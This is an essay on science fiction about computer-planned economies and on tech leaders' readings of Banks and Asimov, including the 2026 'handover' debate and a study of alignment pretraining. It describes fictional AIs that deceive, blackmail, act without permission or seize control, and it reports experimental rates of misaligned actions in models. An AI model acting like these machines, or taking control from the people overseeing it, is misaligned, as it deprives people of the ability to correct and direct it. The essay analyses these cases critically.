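When Gaidar freed Russian prices in 1992, Mises seemed to have won the argument about economic planning that he had started in 1920. Within a few years, science fiction writers had reopened it. Most of them were on the left and knew the case against planning well, and they could imagine far better computers than Gosplan's. The machines in their books usually calculate well enough to run an economy, but might not run it for people's benefit.

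### MacLeod's two theories

The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod had been thinking about the problem since the 1970s, when he was a Trotskyist who believed in central planning under democratic control. Towards the end of that decade he came across the calculation argument in a pamphlet by David Ramsay Steele. In a statement reprinted in *O problema do cálculo económico numa economia planificada* (2012), MacLeod says he didn't fully understand it but couldn't leave it alone. In the 1980s, books by Alec Nove and Geoffrey Hodgson gave him versions of it that made sense to a socialist. He later became interested in market socialism, which keeps markets but does away with capitalist owners. He thinks Cockshott and his colleagues have the only serious socialist arguments against it, though he lacks the mathematics to follow them in detail. (His local socialist party, meanwhile, was promising to freeze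 supermarket prices. "Sometimes I wonder why I bother," he wrote.)

Trotsky himself accepted part of the argument, writing in 1932 that only a universal mind, able to follow every process in nature and society at once, could draw up a faultless plan in advance. In a *Response* to critics, MacLeod (2015) recalls that some of his old comrades understood both this problem and computers. They set out to influence socialist administrations, starting with Ken Livingstone's in London, and he says they have since worked their way up to China.

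MacLeod's first novel, *The Star Fraction* (1995), began the Fall Revolution series. In an introduction to the American edition, MacLeod (2008) describes two theories that troubled him while he wrote it. Marx argued that technology changes faster than law and custom, so capitalism keeps producing upheavals. Mises argued that an industrial society can't do without property and prices. MacLeod saw no reason why both couldn't be true, and asked, "What if capitalism is unstable, and socialism is impossible?"

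MacLeod also hinted in the novel at a link between Mises's argument and the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's argument that a computer can't think. Searle imagined a man in a room who answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. MacLeod had seen a television series in which Gosplan worked in much the same way. Paper came in, people processed it by rule, and paper went out, with no necessary connection to the real world.

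The comparison is a weaker objection to planning than it seems. In Hayek's account, people who use the price of tin don't need to know why it has changed, so a market doesn't understand the economy either. Gosplan suffered more from false figures in the reports it received than from a lack of understanding, and a clerk who understood economics perfectly would have received the same figures.

### The Solar Union

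MacLeod's third novel, *The Cassini Division* (1998), is set in the twenty-fourth century, when the Solar Union, a socialist society without money, controls most of the inner Solar System. Ericson (1998) notes in a review for a libertarian newsletter that a golden statue of Mises stands in the hall of the Union's Central Planning Board. Lange had suggested such a statue in the 1930s.

MacLeod says little about how the Board does its calculations. Olson, in another review of *The Cassini Division*, explains that nanotechnology gives everyone practically unlimited material wealth. If so, the Board, like the Culture, does not need the market prices that Mises thought economic calculation required. A mailing-list contributor called Robin complained that MacLeod was "never very clear how it worked". Broderick (2000), in *Re: MacLeod's Cassini Division*, answered that nobody can judge MacLeod's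 views from this novel alone. In Reason's interview *Anarchies, States, and Utopias*, MacLeod called himself more libertarian than socialist and said he had seen no new evidence that an economy without markets was viable.

People in the Union can overrule their leaders. The narrator, Ellen May Ngwethu, a member of the Union's elite defence force, wants to bomb the "fast folk", posthuman minds on Jupiter descended from people who moved into computers. Her colleagues vote to try talking to them first. *Ken Macleod* (2025), a review by a socialist blogger, praises how MacLeod shows democracy at work: collective decisions set a framework, and anyone with an idea is expected to lead in carrying it out.

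The Union doesn't depend on anyone's good will. Bonded labourers worked out its philosophy, the "true knowledge", from the few nineteenth-century books in their camp library. They concluded that people are free to do whatever is in their power, and that joining forces gives them more power. *Some Paths to the True Knowledge* (Shalizi, 2015) illustrates the reasoning with two bandits, Alice and Babur. If they cooperate on a raid, each takes $1,000. If both betray each other, neither gets anything. If only one betrays the other, the traitor gets $2,000 and the other loses $500.

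Suppose Alice cooperates until Babur betrays her, and then stops. If Babur stays loyal, he earns $10,000 over ten raids on villages. If he keeps betraying her, he earns $2,000 from the first raid and nothing from the other nine.

The argument works only if each bandit can hurt the other. A planner that people couldn't hurt would lose nothing by betraying them, so under the true knowledge it would have no reason to be kind. Shalizi worries about the same danger among human beings, because under the true knowledge the weak would have reason to obey whenever they couldn't unite, and rulers would have reason to concede nothing unless it benefited them.

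Ellen wants to destroy the fast folk while the Union still can. When Mary-Lou Smith asks why more powerful beings shouldn't be better than people rather than worse, Ellen replies, "Because good means good for us!" Mary-Lou asks who "us" is, and says that any minds able to work together can form an "us". Shalizi thinks Ellen loses this argument unless she can wipe out the fast folk, which would leave nobody to cooperate with or fear.

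Ellen's own side may have a superhuman mind too. According to the review *The Cassini Division, by Ken MacLeod*, her force uses mechanical computers because the enemy can infect any digital one. But *The Sky Road* (1999), which gives the same world a different future, shows a communist army with mechanical computers under the control of a rogue AI. The army is called the Sheenisov, and the AI is called the General and has its own agenda, according to Kirkus Reviews. The Sheenisov are the people who spread the true knowledge. When Reason's interviewer suggested that an AI also guides the Solar Union, MacLeod said that few people had spotted it. He called *The Cassini Division* "a war of one artificial intelligence against its rivals". Mechanical computers could keep the rivals out but would not protect against an AI already in charge.

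New Mars, a planet on the far side of a wormhole, represents the market side of the debate. It has private property but no state. A crew from the Union picks up its country music about unemployment, drink and betrayal as they approach, and concludes that life under capitalism must be hell, but New Mars works reasonably well. Yee (2003), in a review of *The Cassini Division*, suggests that both systems work largely because people are used to them, since many of the characters are centuries old. That would make the novel poor evidence for either side, and MacLeod didn't intend it to favor one. He told *Reason* that his attractive societies survive only while outside forces happen to balance, and that each book in the series undermines the others.

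### The economy that people can't afford

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) depicts a future in which markets prevail over planning, to the detriment of human beings. The early chapters follow Manfred Macx, who gives away ideas that make other people rich and lives on what they give him in thanks. One of his projects is software that would plan an economy better than a market can. In the second chapter, he travels to Rome to "make a stand against the laws of economics" and to set companies free.

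Manfred has already freed quite a few. A lawyer wakes him with a call about a company he supposedly directs. Manfred looks it up and finds that he is only a technical contractor. Its president, secretary and chair are three other companies, which own all the shares in equal parts and have rules written in Python, a programming language. He gives the lawyer their names and hangs up.

The scene is a joke, but it also shows how people could lose control of a market. Shareholders correct a badly run company by replacing its directors. If the shareholders are also companies, and programs run all of them, the correction still happens, but without any human involvement. The companies could keep buying machine tools from one another at real prices, so Mises's accountant would still have the prices he needs.

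In the later chapters, Stross's artificial minds have built an economy too fast and complicated for anyone with an ordinary human brain to compete in. They take the inner planets apart to make computers, and the remaining humans retreat to the outer Solar System. The machines' economy does not exist to meet the needs of biological human beings, a purpose that Marszalski (2021), in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, observes people have always taken for granted.

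People in a computer-run economy could find work and still not earn enough to eat. In the workshop that illustrated Kantorovich's method, machine 1 was slower at making both parts but still had useful work to do. The same reasoning suggests that people could sell something to the machines, however clever the machines became. But people, unlike machine 1, need food. If a woman can earn 5 credits a day, and growing her food takes land and sunlight that a computer company would rent for 50, she can't afford the food.

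The prices in this example are correct, because they show that the companies will pay more for sunlight than she can. Banks complained that a market can't distinguish unsold bread from hungry people, but here there is no unsold bread. A planner, or a government that taxed the companies, could set aside some land to feed her, but neither has enough power by the time the planets are coming apart.

A reviewer in Call to Reason's *A Book* asks why Stross's machine economy should be beyond human understanding, when anyone who makes the effort can understand even the securities behind the subprime mortgage crisis. The objection is fair, but understanding the economy wouldn't help the woman with 5 credits, who may already know why she is hungry. And someone who needs a month to work out what the machines did this morning can't trade against them.

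Stross mostly agrees with Hayek and Mises on calculation, since his machines allocate resources extremely well without a central plan, but he drops their assumption that the customers would be human.

### Quantum planning in *2312*

In Kim Stanley Robinson's *2312* (2012), many people on Earth have the opposite problem, because machines haven't become cheap enough to replace them. Short's *Dream Worlds Here and There* quotes a passage that calls them "the cheapest robots around" and says they will do almost anything for three thousand calories a day, a few comforts and a jolt of fear. Most of the Earth is still capitalist, but many settlements elsewhere in the Solar System belong to the Mondragon Accord, which has a planned economy.

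Robinson named the Mondragon Accord after a Basque town with a network of worker cooperatives. Its settlements began as scientific stations that gave everyone food and a room, as Antarctic stations do, and they extended this arrangement as they grew. Political struggle decides the economy's purpose, and a quantum computer, or "qube", then calculates the year's plan in less than a second, the time Lange had said it would take. According to the reading notes in Libarynth's *2312*, the Accord's AIs keep correcting the plan several times a second.

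In one of the imaginary history texts between his chapters, Robinson writes that people sometimes call this system "the Albert-Hahnel model, or the Spuffordized Soviet cybernetic model". The reference to Spufford is an odd compliment, since he had written about how such a model failed.

The two names also refer to quite different ideas. The Americans Michael Albert and Robin Hahnel advocate an economy in which councils of workers and consumers propose what they will make and use, then revise their proposals over several rounds until they fit together. Soviet cyberneticists like Glushkov wanted a computer to find the plan. If a settlement asks for more copper than there is, Albert and Hahnel would have its members reconsider, while Glushkov's computer would cut their share. Robinson treats the two ideas as one, so it isn't clear how much say the settlement has.

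Some readers noticed the gap. One commenter, quoted in Obsidian Rook's *KSR_2312* (2018), struggled to understand the economy and suspected that Robinson was fuzzy about it too. Obsidian Rook agrees that "we don't see too much of how this actually works" and notes that nobody in the book seems to worry what anything costs. The heroes take whatever they need for the greater good and mention that they will have to replace it later. But they are insiders, so their lives may reveal little about how everyone else gets things. Ernie Yanarella, a political scientist writing in Strange Horizons, welcomes the Accord as democratic and post-capitalist without asking how its planning works.

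Robinson could reply that a novel isn't a manual and that his history texts are meant to be fragments. But the missing part matters because it is the part Hayek asked about. Cooperatives might help with it. A reader commenting on MacLeod's 2010 blog post about *Red Plenty* cites Hilary Wainwright's argument that workers have the kind of scattered knowledge Hayek credited to entrepreneurs. But a cooperative, like a Soviet factory, might withhold this knowledge to get an easier year.

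The Accord also keeps some markets. Necessities are free, but people may buy and sell other things in a "marginal economy" full of fraud and adventure. One of the history texts compares it to rugby and recommends it as a hobby. The commenter asked what capitalism could mean if the means of production have no owners apart from the people who use them.

Another difficulty arises where the two systems meet. Suppose someone makes trumpets for sale and gets the brass from the Accord for free. A profit shows that people like the trumpets, but not that trumpets were the best use for the brass, which might have gone into air pumps. To find that out, the Accord would have to charge the trumpet maker what the brass is worth elsewhere. Its qubes could calculate this shadow price, so markets at the margin would still depend on the plan.

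### Loyal machines and the other kind

Members of the Accord can change it at a conference every five years. If the AIs make three corrections a second, they will make about 470 million between conferences. Nobody could review them all, so people have to trust the qubes, and much of the plot concerns whether they should.

According to KimStanleyRobinson.info's synopsis of *2312*, someone destroys a city on Mercury with a swarm of pebbles that converge from many directions. Only qubes could have calculated the orbits. The artist Swan Er Hong and the inspector Jean Genette then discover a second attack, on Venus's protective sunshield, that would have killed everyone on the planet. Genette theorizes that people who disliked the sunshield asked qubes for the best way to get rid of it, and a poorly constrained algorithm supplied one. The Phools made the same mistake when they asked Lem's machine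 for harmony.

Investigators have also found about 400 qubes with human bodies, which program themselves and seem to have no emotions. The authorities round them up and exile them from the Solar System on a starship, along with the man who designed them. A few escape, and Swan lets one of them go.

Exiling the 400 robots deals with the qubes that look like people, but the qubes that plan the economy are still at work, and nobody proposes to exile those. Early in *2312*, an expert on qubes shows Swan a map of power in the Solar System, with red dots for humans and blue for computers. The blue dots are larger and more numerous, and the exile would hardly change that. Robinson assumes that the planning qubes can do the calculations. His plot is about disloyal machines, but the characters go on relying on the most powerful ones with no better guarantee than before.

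Kim Stanley Robinson returned to the calculation debate in *The Ministry for the Future* (2020). Barber (2025), in *Touring Post-Capitalist Imaginaries after 2008*, quotes a passage in which a software team answers Hayek's claim that planners can't collect and correlate information fast enough. The team argues that computers have become so powerful that "the Red Plenty argument has gotten stronger and stronger". In *Red Plenty*, Shaidullin makes this argument, and Spufford gave Mokhov the better lines. Faster computers help planners correlate information, but the difficulty of collecting it had defeated Mokhov.

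### Two other presents

Two more novels from 2020 use alternate history instead of a far-future setting. Barber describes both as attempts to imagine life after capitalism without a convenient miracle such as *Star Trek*'s replicators, but they settle the calculation debate in opposite ways.

In Carl Neville's *Eminent Domain*, good computers arrived in time to save Soviet planning, and Britain is a People's Republic with plenty of leisure and legal drugs. A planning system called Pro/Diss uses AI and robots to direct production and distribution. A Russian character calls it "beautiful, sublime, crystalline", but the plot doesn't test this claim. It concerns an assassination, apparently ordered from the United States, and an investigation by an organisation called Security and Services Facilitation.

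One branch of this organisation provides food, energy and childcare, while the other handles security. People who fall out with the security branch might reasonably worry about losing those services. The Soviet government worries that Britain has become too democratic for the good of the alliance. Neville's planners can evidently do the economic calculations, and the danger comes from spies, allies and police.

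Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, keeps the market in *Another Now*. His characters contact a parallel world in which activists used the 2008 financial crisis to dismantle investment banking and end the trade in company shares. Everyone has an account at the central bank, which deposits a small sum each month, and workers can take their personal capital with them when they change companies. A permanent auction of commercial land raises money for social housing.

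Varoufakis accepts Mises's argument about prices but rejects his argument about ownership. Companies in his fictional world can still compare the cost of coal with the cost of machine tools, but the companies themselves have no market price. In our world, a rising share price helps a company with a good idea raise money, so his world needs another way to determine which companies should grow. The nearest thing to a machine planner is the International Monetary Project, an almost fully automated system that balances trade between countries and creates money for clean energy, schools and hospitals in poorer regions. Like Heinlein's accumulator, it helps determine how much people can spend, while the market determines what they get.

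## What technologists took from the Culture and Asimov

Several people who run the largest technology companies admire Banks's Culture novels, even though Banks was a socialist and the Culture has no companies. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects many of their statements. These show that they borrowed names from Banks, liked the future he imagined, and in one case used a Culture novel in an argument. There is very little sign that the books changed what anyone built.

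### Names and favourites

Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook picked *The Player of Games* in 2015 for A Year of Books, his public reading list. Jeff Bezos called Banks "a huge personal favourite" when Amazon was planning to adapt the Culture novels for television, a project it has since dropped. Boucher and McAvan's abstract also lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among those who say they read Banks, but their article cites only commentators who compare Altman's plans with the Culture.

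Elon Musk has borrowed the most. He named his family office Excession, and his rocket company, SpaceX, lands its boosters on floating platforms named after two Culture ships, *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*. (Boucher and McAvan mistakenly say that these are the names of rockets.) In June 2018 he wrote that he was "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* (2025) reports that a *Guardian* writer responded by asking whether Musk had read any of the books.

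The names suggest that he had, but they are weak evidence of what he wants to build, since anyone can name a platform after a spaceship. Boucher and McAvan read much more into the family office's name, arguing that Musk identifies with the mysterious sphere in *Excession* as a superior intellect who manipulates everyone else towards a goal only he can see. They quote nothing from Musk to support this, and people often name companies after things in books they enjoyed.

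### A picture of the future

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, treats the Culture as a forecast, or at least a hope. According to Boucher and McAvan, he called the series "brilliant" in 2018, and in 2020 he said it represented how the universe would look after humanity had built AI and was living alongside it. He has also called it "formative", which suggests it influenced him early, but he does not name a decision it affected in any of these remarks.

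Musk went into more detail in July 2026, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). He told the magazine's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that robots would then provide more than anyone could consume. He said money "won't matter in 2036" and compared future work to growing vegetables at home when the shop sells better ones, which people do because they like it and their friends appreciate it. He said the best description he had read of such a future was in the Culture books.

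Musk only recommended Banks's books, but the historian Niall Ferguson writes in *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* (2026) that Musk was "explicitly acknowledging" that his ideas about AI's impact came straight from Banks. Musk came closer to acknowledging an influence when he said that *Star Wars*, the first film he saw in a cinema, may have had "a profound effect" on him.

Musk's opinions on AI have also changed, and the novels can't explain why, since they stayed the same. He described himself as Banks's kind of anarchist in 2018, and in 2023 he signed a call to slow AI down. Minton Beddoes reminded him that as recently as 2025 he had put the chance of robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. In 2026 he told her he had decided to "look on the bright side", because he could see no way to stop AI. He may well have found the Culture more appealing once he concluded that superintelligent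 machines were coming anyway.

### The Culture with shareholders

Minton Beddoes asked what people would live on after they lost their jobs but before money stopped mattering. Musk proposed that the US Treasury send everyone checks. He said this wouldn't cause inflation as long as the output of goods grew faster than the supply of money.

His arithmetic is right on average. If output doubles while the government increases the money supply by half, there is three quarters as much money for each unit of goods, so prices fall by about a quarter, provided people spend their money as quickly as before. Heinlein's accumulator used almost the same rule. But some prices could still rise. Robots can make more cars but not more land in the middle of London, and people might spend their checks bidding against one another for that land. The rule also doesn't determine how large the checks should be or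 who gets to decide.

Nobody in the Culture owns the factories. When asked whether ordinary people should have a share in the gains from AI, Musk said "Sure" and pointed out that anyone can buy shares in SpaceX now that it is public. Buying shares helps only people with money to invest. Minton Beddoes put Musk's share of the votes in SpaceX at about 80 percent, and Musk said he needed control to make investments that take five or ten years to pay off. He expects that control to stop mattering once an AI is in charge.

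| | The Culture | Musk's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Free to anyone who asks | More than anyone could consume |
| Work | Optional | Optional |
| Money | None | Government checks until money stops mattering |
| Factories | No owners | Shareholders |
| Major decisions | Minds, with citizens' votes | AI that has "good values" |

Musk didn't mention the Culture's votes, or its habit of deceiving people for their own good. When Minton Beddoes remarked that Banks was a socialist, Musk said he wasn't sure he entirely agreed. But Banks was a socialist, and Ferguson notes that he publicly supported the Scottish Socialist Party, which stood well to the left of Labour.

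Musk, however, reads the novels more accurately than some of their left-wing admirers do when it comes to who holds power. Minton Beddoes objected that people in the Culture have no agency. Musk replied that they do, and both seemed to agree that people's agency was small compared with a Mind's. He thinks people are about as likely to control a superintelligence as chimpanzees are to control people. When she reminded him of his old warning that AI would keep us as pet Labradors, he said Labradors were "pretty happy creatures". Banks himself had compared people aboard starships to pets.

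Banks expected socialism to grow out of self-sufficient space habitats. Musk could also claim to be working towards such habitats, but one that depended on a single company for its air and rockets would not be self-sufficient, so Banks's argument would not apply to it.

### Bad fans and liberals

In his Literary Hub article, Tobias Carroll borrows the critic Emily Nussbaum's term "bad fans" for people who love a work but miss its point. He thinks this is the most charitable description of Musk as a reader of Banks. Carroll has good evidence of Banks's politics, including that Banks destroyed his passport to protest the invasion of Iraq. But a reader can like a novelist's machines and reject his politics without misunderstanding either. The charge is fairer when the reader also claims to share the politics, as Musk did in 2018.

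Ferguson has the opposite complaint, that Musk trusts Banks too much. He lists four assumptions behind the Culture:

- AI produces limitless abundance.
- Its priorities match those of many humanlike species.
- People can travel between galaxies.
- The universe contains many civilisations.

He doubts all four, but the last two have no bearing on Musk's forecast, since robots could make everyone on Earth rich without anyone travelling between galaxies. His doubt about the machines' priorities matters most. Musk answers that a curious, "maximally truth-seeking" AI will probably foster humanity. But curiosity doesn't guarantee kindness in Musk's AI or in Banks's Minds, since an AI could be curious about how people behave in a famine.

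In November 2026 the critic Paul Graham Raven began rereading all of Banks's science fiction to find out how left-wing fans and "market-fundamentalist titans of the tech world" can both admire the Culture. *cultural critique commencing* builds on Alan Jacobs's argument in *The New Atlantis* that the Culture is a liberal utopia rather than an anarchist one. Raven suggests that both groups are closer to the liberal centre, and to each other, than they would like to believe.

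Raven may be right about some of them, but a simpler explanation is that the Culture has many features and each group can choose which to admire. Musk and Hassabis talk about abundance and living with AI, while readers on the left say more about the absence of owners. If Raven were right, the two groups would probably praise the same things, such as the freedom to live as one pleases. A comparison of what each group has written about the books could test this.

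Boucher and McAvan have the harshest theory, which is that technologists need a story that justifies the disruption AI may cause in the near future, such as mass unemployment, by promising plenty later. In their reading, the excuse comes from Special Circumstances, which does evil to bring about good. They add that fiction didn't determine what Silicon Valley does, and that Banks serves as a ready-made vision for people who already had reasons for their plans. This more modest claim fits the evidence better, since none of the executives they quote mentions Special Circumstances as a justification for anything.

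### Amodei and *The Player of Games*

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicts in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) that powerful AI could cure most diseases and greatly reduce poverty. He ends the essay by discussing the Culture novel *The Player of Games*. He interprets Gurgeh's victory over the emperor of Azad as showing that the Culture's values can win even in a game designed by a ruthlessly competitive society.

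In a passage quoted in *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, he explains that these values win because they are "the sum of a million small decisions that have clear moral force". His example begins with the idea that children shouldn't die of diseases we can prevent. Most people will agree, and it is then hard to deny that all children deserve the same protection, or that everyone should work together to provide it. Each step wins more people over, whereas cruelty tends to divide them. (Boucher and McAvan give him a different reason, that the Culture uses AI to cut competition short. In the essay, AI only speeds up a process that was already under way.)

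*The Player of Games* is poor evidence for Amodei's claim that cooperative values are a winning strategy, because Banks decided who would win. Special Circumstances, the Culture's ruthless secret service, also blackmails and steers Gurgeh before he wins, and its drone reflects the shot that kills the emperor. At most, the story shows that cooperative values can win with that kind of help. Amodei mentions none of this, but his argument doesn't depend on the novel.

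Another critique, *machina deus*, finds in the essay "a deep longing for a submission to gods". The evidence is mostly the essay's title, which comes from a poem, and its closing paragraphs on Banks. Those paragraphs are about moral ideas that people reach by themselves, so they don't support the charge very well. The essay's earlier speculation about the economy supports it better, and that speculation became part of a public quarrel two years later.

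### What they built

Neuralink, the brain-implant company Musk founded in 2016, is the strongest candidate for a design that came from Banks. That year Musk was using Banks's term "neural lace" for a mesh in the brain that connects a person to computers, and he hoped it would help people keep up with AI. But researchers had already been putting electrodes into people's brains for years, and in the novels a neural lace doesn't let anyone keep up with a Mind. Banks may have given Musk a name and a vivid example for a project he would have wanted anyway.

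Asimov's Laws have had a more definite, though small, effect. In January 2024 Google DeepMind described AutoRT, a system in which language models suggest tasks for robots in offices. The company gave the models a "Robot Constitution", which it said was partly inspired by the Three Laws. The announcement quotes the rule that a robot may not injure a human being, but not the clause about inaction, which gave Asimov's Machines their reason to take over. More practical rules exclude tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances.

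DeepMind did not rely on the constitution alone to keep people safe. Its robots also stopped automatically if the force on their joints became too great, and a human supervisor with an off switch kept them in sight.

In a 2017 interview with *Rolling Stone*, Musk said Asimov's *Foundation* books had taught him to take actions that would prolong civilisation and shorten any dark age. He told *The Economist* that he wants the actions that "propagate consciousness into the future to the maximum degree possible". This is an objective function, and like the Zeroth Law it doesn't mention individuals. A crowded Mars would meet this goal whether or not the people there were happy. *Foundation* may be the clearest case of fiction influencing a large project, since Musk gives the same reason for building rockets. But he gave these explanations years after he started SpaceX, and people tend to remember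 the influences that make the best story.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that stories such as Asimov's, once thought experiments, now serve as political forecasts, which distract governments from the harm existing software does to workers. This criticism applies better to Musk's interview than to AutoRT, whose designers borrowed a sentence from Asimov but also installed an off switch.

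### The quarrel over handover

In November 2026, AI industry leaders argued publicly about whether people should eventually let superintelligent AI make their most important decisions. People in San Francisco call this "handover", and the idea closely resembles the Culture. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) defines handover as a future in which humanity gives up control to a godlike AI and lives on in comfort, but no longer decides the direction of its civilisation.

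Teslo quotes Scott Alexander, the blogger behind *Slate Star Codex*. Alexander would consider telling such an AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit" if people could satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned. The Phools gave Lem's machine almost the same freedom without checking it first. Teslo doubts that anyone could confirm that an AI was fully aligned, and asks when most of humanity would have consented.

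*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that many people at Anthropic expected a handover of society to AI and often approved of it. They compared it to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive less once the figures show that a car drives more safely than a person. The article also quotes Amodei's 2024 essay, in which he speculated that AI systems might distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps using a standard derived from human values. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept such a "handover", and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

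Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him about the slogans.

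Not everyone accepted the denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that his writing reasonably suggests support for handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. However, the sentence about distributing resources described one possible economy without recommending it, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often spoken in favour of human control.

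His distinction between governing and doing a job is clear for cars, because passengers and the public agree that cars shouldn't crash, but it is much less clear for a machine planner. Deciding who gets flats or hospital beds is a job, and a computer might do it faster than an official, but it also means choosing between people, which is a large part of governing. A handover can also happen without a government announcing it. Asimov's Machines only give advice, but Ching's post still became a sinecure. A better test than the name of the task might be whether people could still refuse the advice and would know enough to do so.

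Nobody quoted in Mills's two reports mentions Banks or Asimov. The first report cites Amodei's essay without saying that it ends with the Culture. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, appealed instead to Genesis, in which God gives people dominion over the Earth. The silence about Banks is hard to interpret. The books may have mattered less to these executives than their earlier praise suggests. But Amodei was denying that he wanted machines to govern, so it would have been an awkward time to mention a society in which they do.

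### Stories as training data

Fiction might also affect AI without influencing executives, because language models are trained on text that includes stories about AI. A model trained on many stories about treacherous computers might learn to behave like them.

Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly, including documents generated for the purpose. They then measured how often each model chose a misaligned action. The rate was 45 percent without the extra documents and 9 percent with many extra documents about well-behaved AI. Extra documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate. Later training to make the models helpful assistants reduced these differences but didn't remove them.

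This is good evidence that what a model reads about AI can affect its behaviour. It is weaker evidence about novels, which make up a tiny part of the training text and are usually less straightforward than documents written for an experiment. Anyone who wanted to add stories about good AI would also have to decide which machines count as good. The Culture's Minds look after trillions of people and rarely harm them, but some of them also lie, blackmail and start a war for reasons they consider good. A model trained on *Excession* could learn to be kind, but it could also learn that a kind machine doesn't need people's permission to act.

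## What the post-capitalist left took from this fiction

After the 2008 financial crisis, several left-wing writers began asking again what could replace capitalism, and some turned to fiction about planned economies. Many were close to left accelerationism, the view that the left should take over capitalism's most advanced technology instead of resisting it. Left accelerationists think capitalism now holds this technology back, and a different economic system could develop it further and use it to free people from work. Owen Hatherley noted in the London Review of Books that two of these writers' books revived a technological optimism that had seemed to vanish from the left in the late 1960s.

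### Dyer-Witheford and *Red Plenty*

The media theorist Nick Dyer-Witheford built his essay "Red Plenty Platforms" (2013) around Spufford's novel. In *Politics, Power and 'Platformativity'*, the introduction to the journal issue that published the essay, Hands (2013) notes that Dyer-Witheford takes seriously the idea of software that could plan a complex economy.

Dyer-Witheford thinks *Red Plenty* can be read as a cautionary tale, a reminder that there is no alternative to capitalism even when capitalism has just crashed. He thinks it can also be read as a record of "unrealized potentialities", a project that failed in the 1960s but might work now. He pursues this second reading and asks what computers the project would need today.

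His question makes sense only if poor computers were a large part of the original problem. He thinks they were, and blames the "pitiful state of the Soviet computer industry" along with officials who saw computerized planning as a threat to their power. Benjamin Peters, a historian of Soviet computing, told him that the fastest computer of 2019 would be about 100 billion times as fast as the Soviet planners' machines of 1969, a figure Peters called "not itself meaningful but still suggestive".

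The formula Shalizi used in 2012 implies that a computer 100 billion times faster can handle a plan about 1,400 times larger in the same time. If a machine of 1969 could have planned 10,000 products, one that much faster could plan about 14 million. That is enough for the 12 million products Nove counted in the Soviet Union, but not for the separate decisions about where each one should go.

Dyer-Witheford recognizes that computing speed is only half the problem, because Hayek had argued that the numbers planners need don't exist until markets produce them. He looks for an answer in Walmart, leaving aside how it treats its workers and suppliers. The critic Fredric Jameson had called the company "the shape of a Utopian future looming through the mist". By the mid-2000s, Walmart's computers were tracking more than 680 million products a week and 20 million customer transactions a day, and reordering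 stock automatically. Dyer-Witheford concludes that the calculation problem is disappearing.

Barcode scanners in shops would not have satisfied Mokhov, the Gosplan official in *Red Plenty*, because they can't detect a manager's lies about what a factory could make. Walmart has less trouble with such lies, but probably more because of competition than because of its scanners. A supplier that understates its capacity may lose the order to a rival, whereas a Soviet factory that did so got an easier target. Dyer-Witheford mentions that false reports played a major role in the Soviet Union's decline, but none of his proposals would give managers a reason to stop sending them.

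### Several plans and a swarm of agents

Dyer-Witheford has a better answer to who chooses the goal. He borrows the "plan factory" that the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis imagined in 1957, where a computer would work out several plans and their consequences. People would vote for one, and the factory would revise it as conditions changed.

Kantorovich took the goal of a plan as given, so letting people vote on plans is an improvement. But all the plans would rely on the same factory reports. If the managers of the viscose factory understated what their machine could do, every plan on the ballot would include too little yarn, and the voters would have no way to tell.

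Planning by repeated votes would also take up a lot of people's time. Dyer-Witheford first suggests moving the discussion to social media, as "Gosplan with 'tweets' and 'likes'", but he isn't keen on everyone watching their phones for the seventh vote on the plan. He then proposes "communist software agents", programs that would negotiate for people at the speed of automated share trading. People would give them rules to follow, such as keeping carbon dioxide below 300 parts per million, raising the incomes of the poorest fifth, and not increasing the labour that goes into a cup of coffee.

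He is partly joking, but his first limit shows how easily an instruction can go wrong. The air already contained nearly 400 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2013, so no plan for the next few years could have met it. A human assistant would have asked what he meant. A program that treated the limit as absolute would have rejected every plan, and one that tried to get as close as possible might have shut down most of industry, including coffee production.

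At the end of the essay, Dyer-Witheford says that his communism would inherit the "left-science fiction imaginaries" of Banks, MacLeod and the novelist Chris Moriarty. He reassures readers who fear intelligent machines that any emerging from his networks would have been programmed originally for "human welfare and ecological protection", not for profit and war. Williamson's and MacLeod's fiction is less reassuring. Williamson's humanoids began with a similar program, and a rogue AI controls the communist army in MacLeod's *The Sky Road*.

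### What the accelerationists cite

Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek published the best-known statement of left accelerationism, the *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), on the website Critical Legal Thinking. The manifesto cites no novels. Its examples are the Soviet experiments with linear programming and Chile's Project Cybersyn, which Salvador Allende's government began in the early 1970s to link factories to central planners. Williams and Srnicek blame the failure of both on "political and technological constraints". Spufford had written about the Soviet experiments three years earlier, but historians had covered them too, so the overlap doesn't show that he influenced the manifesto.

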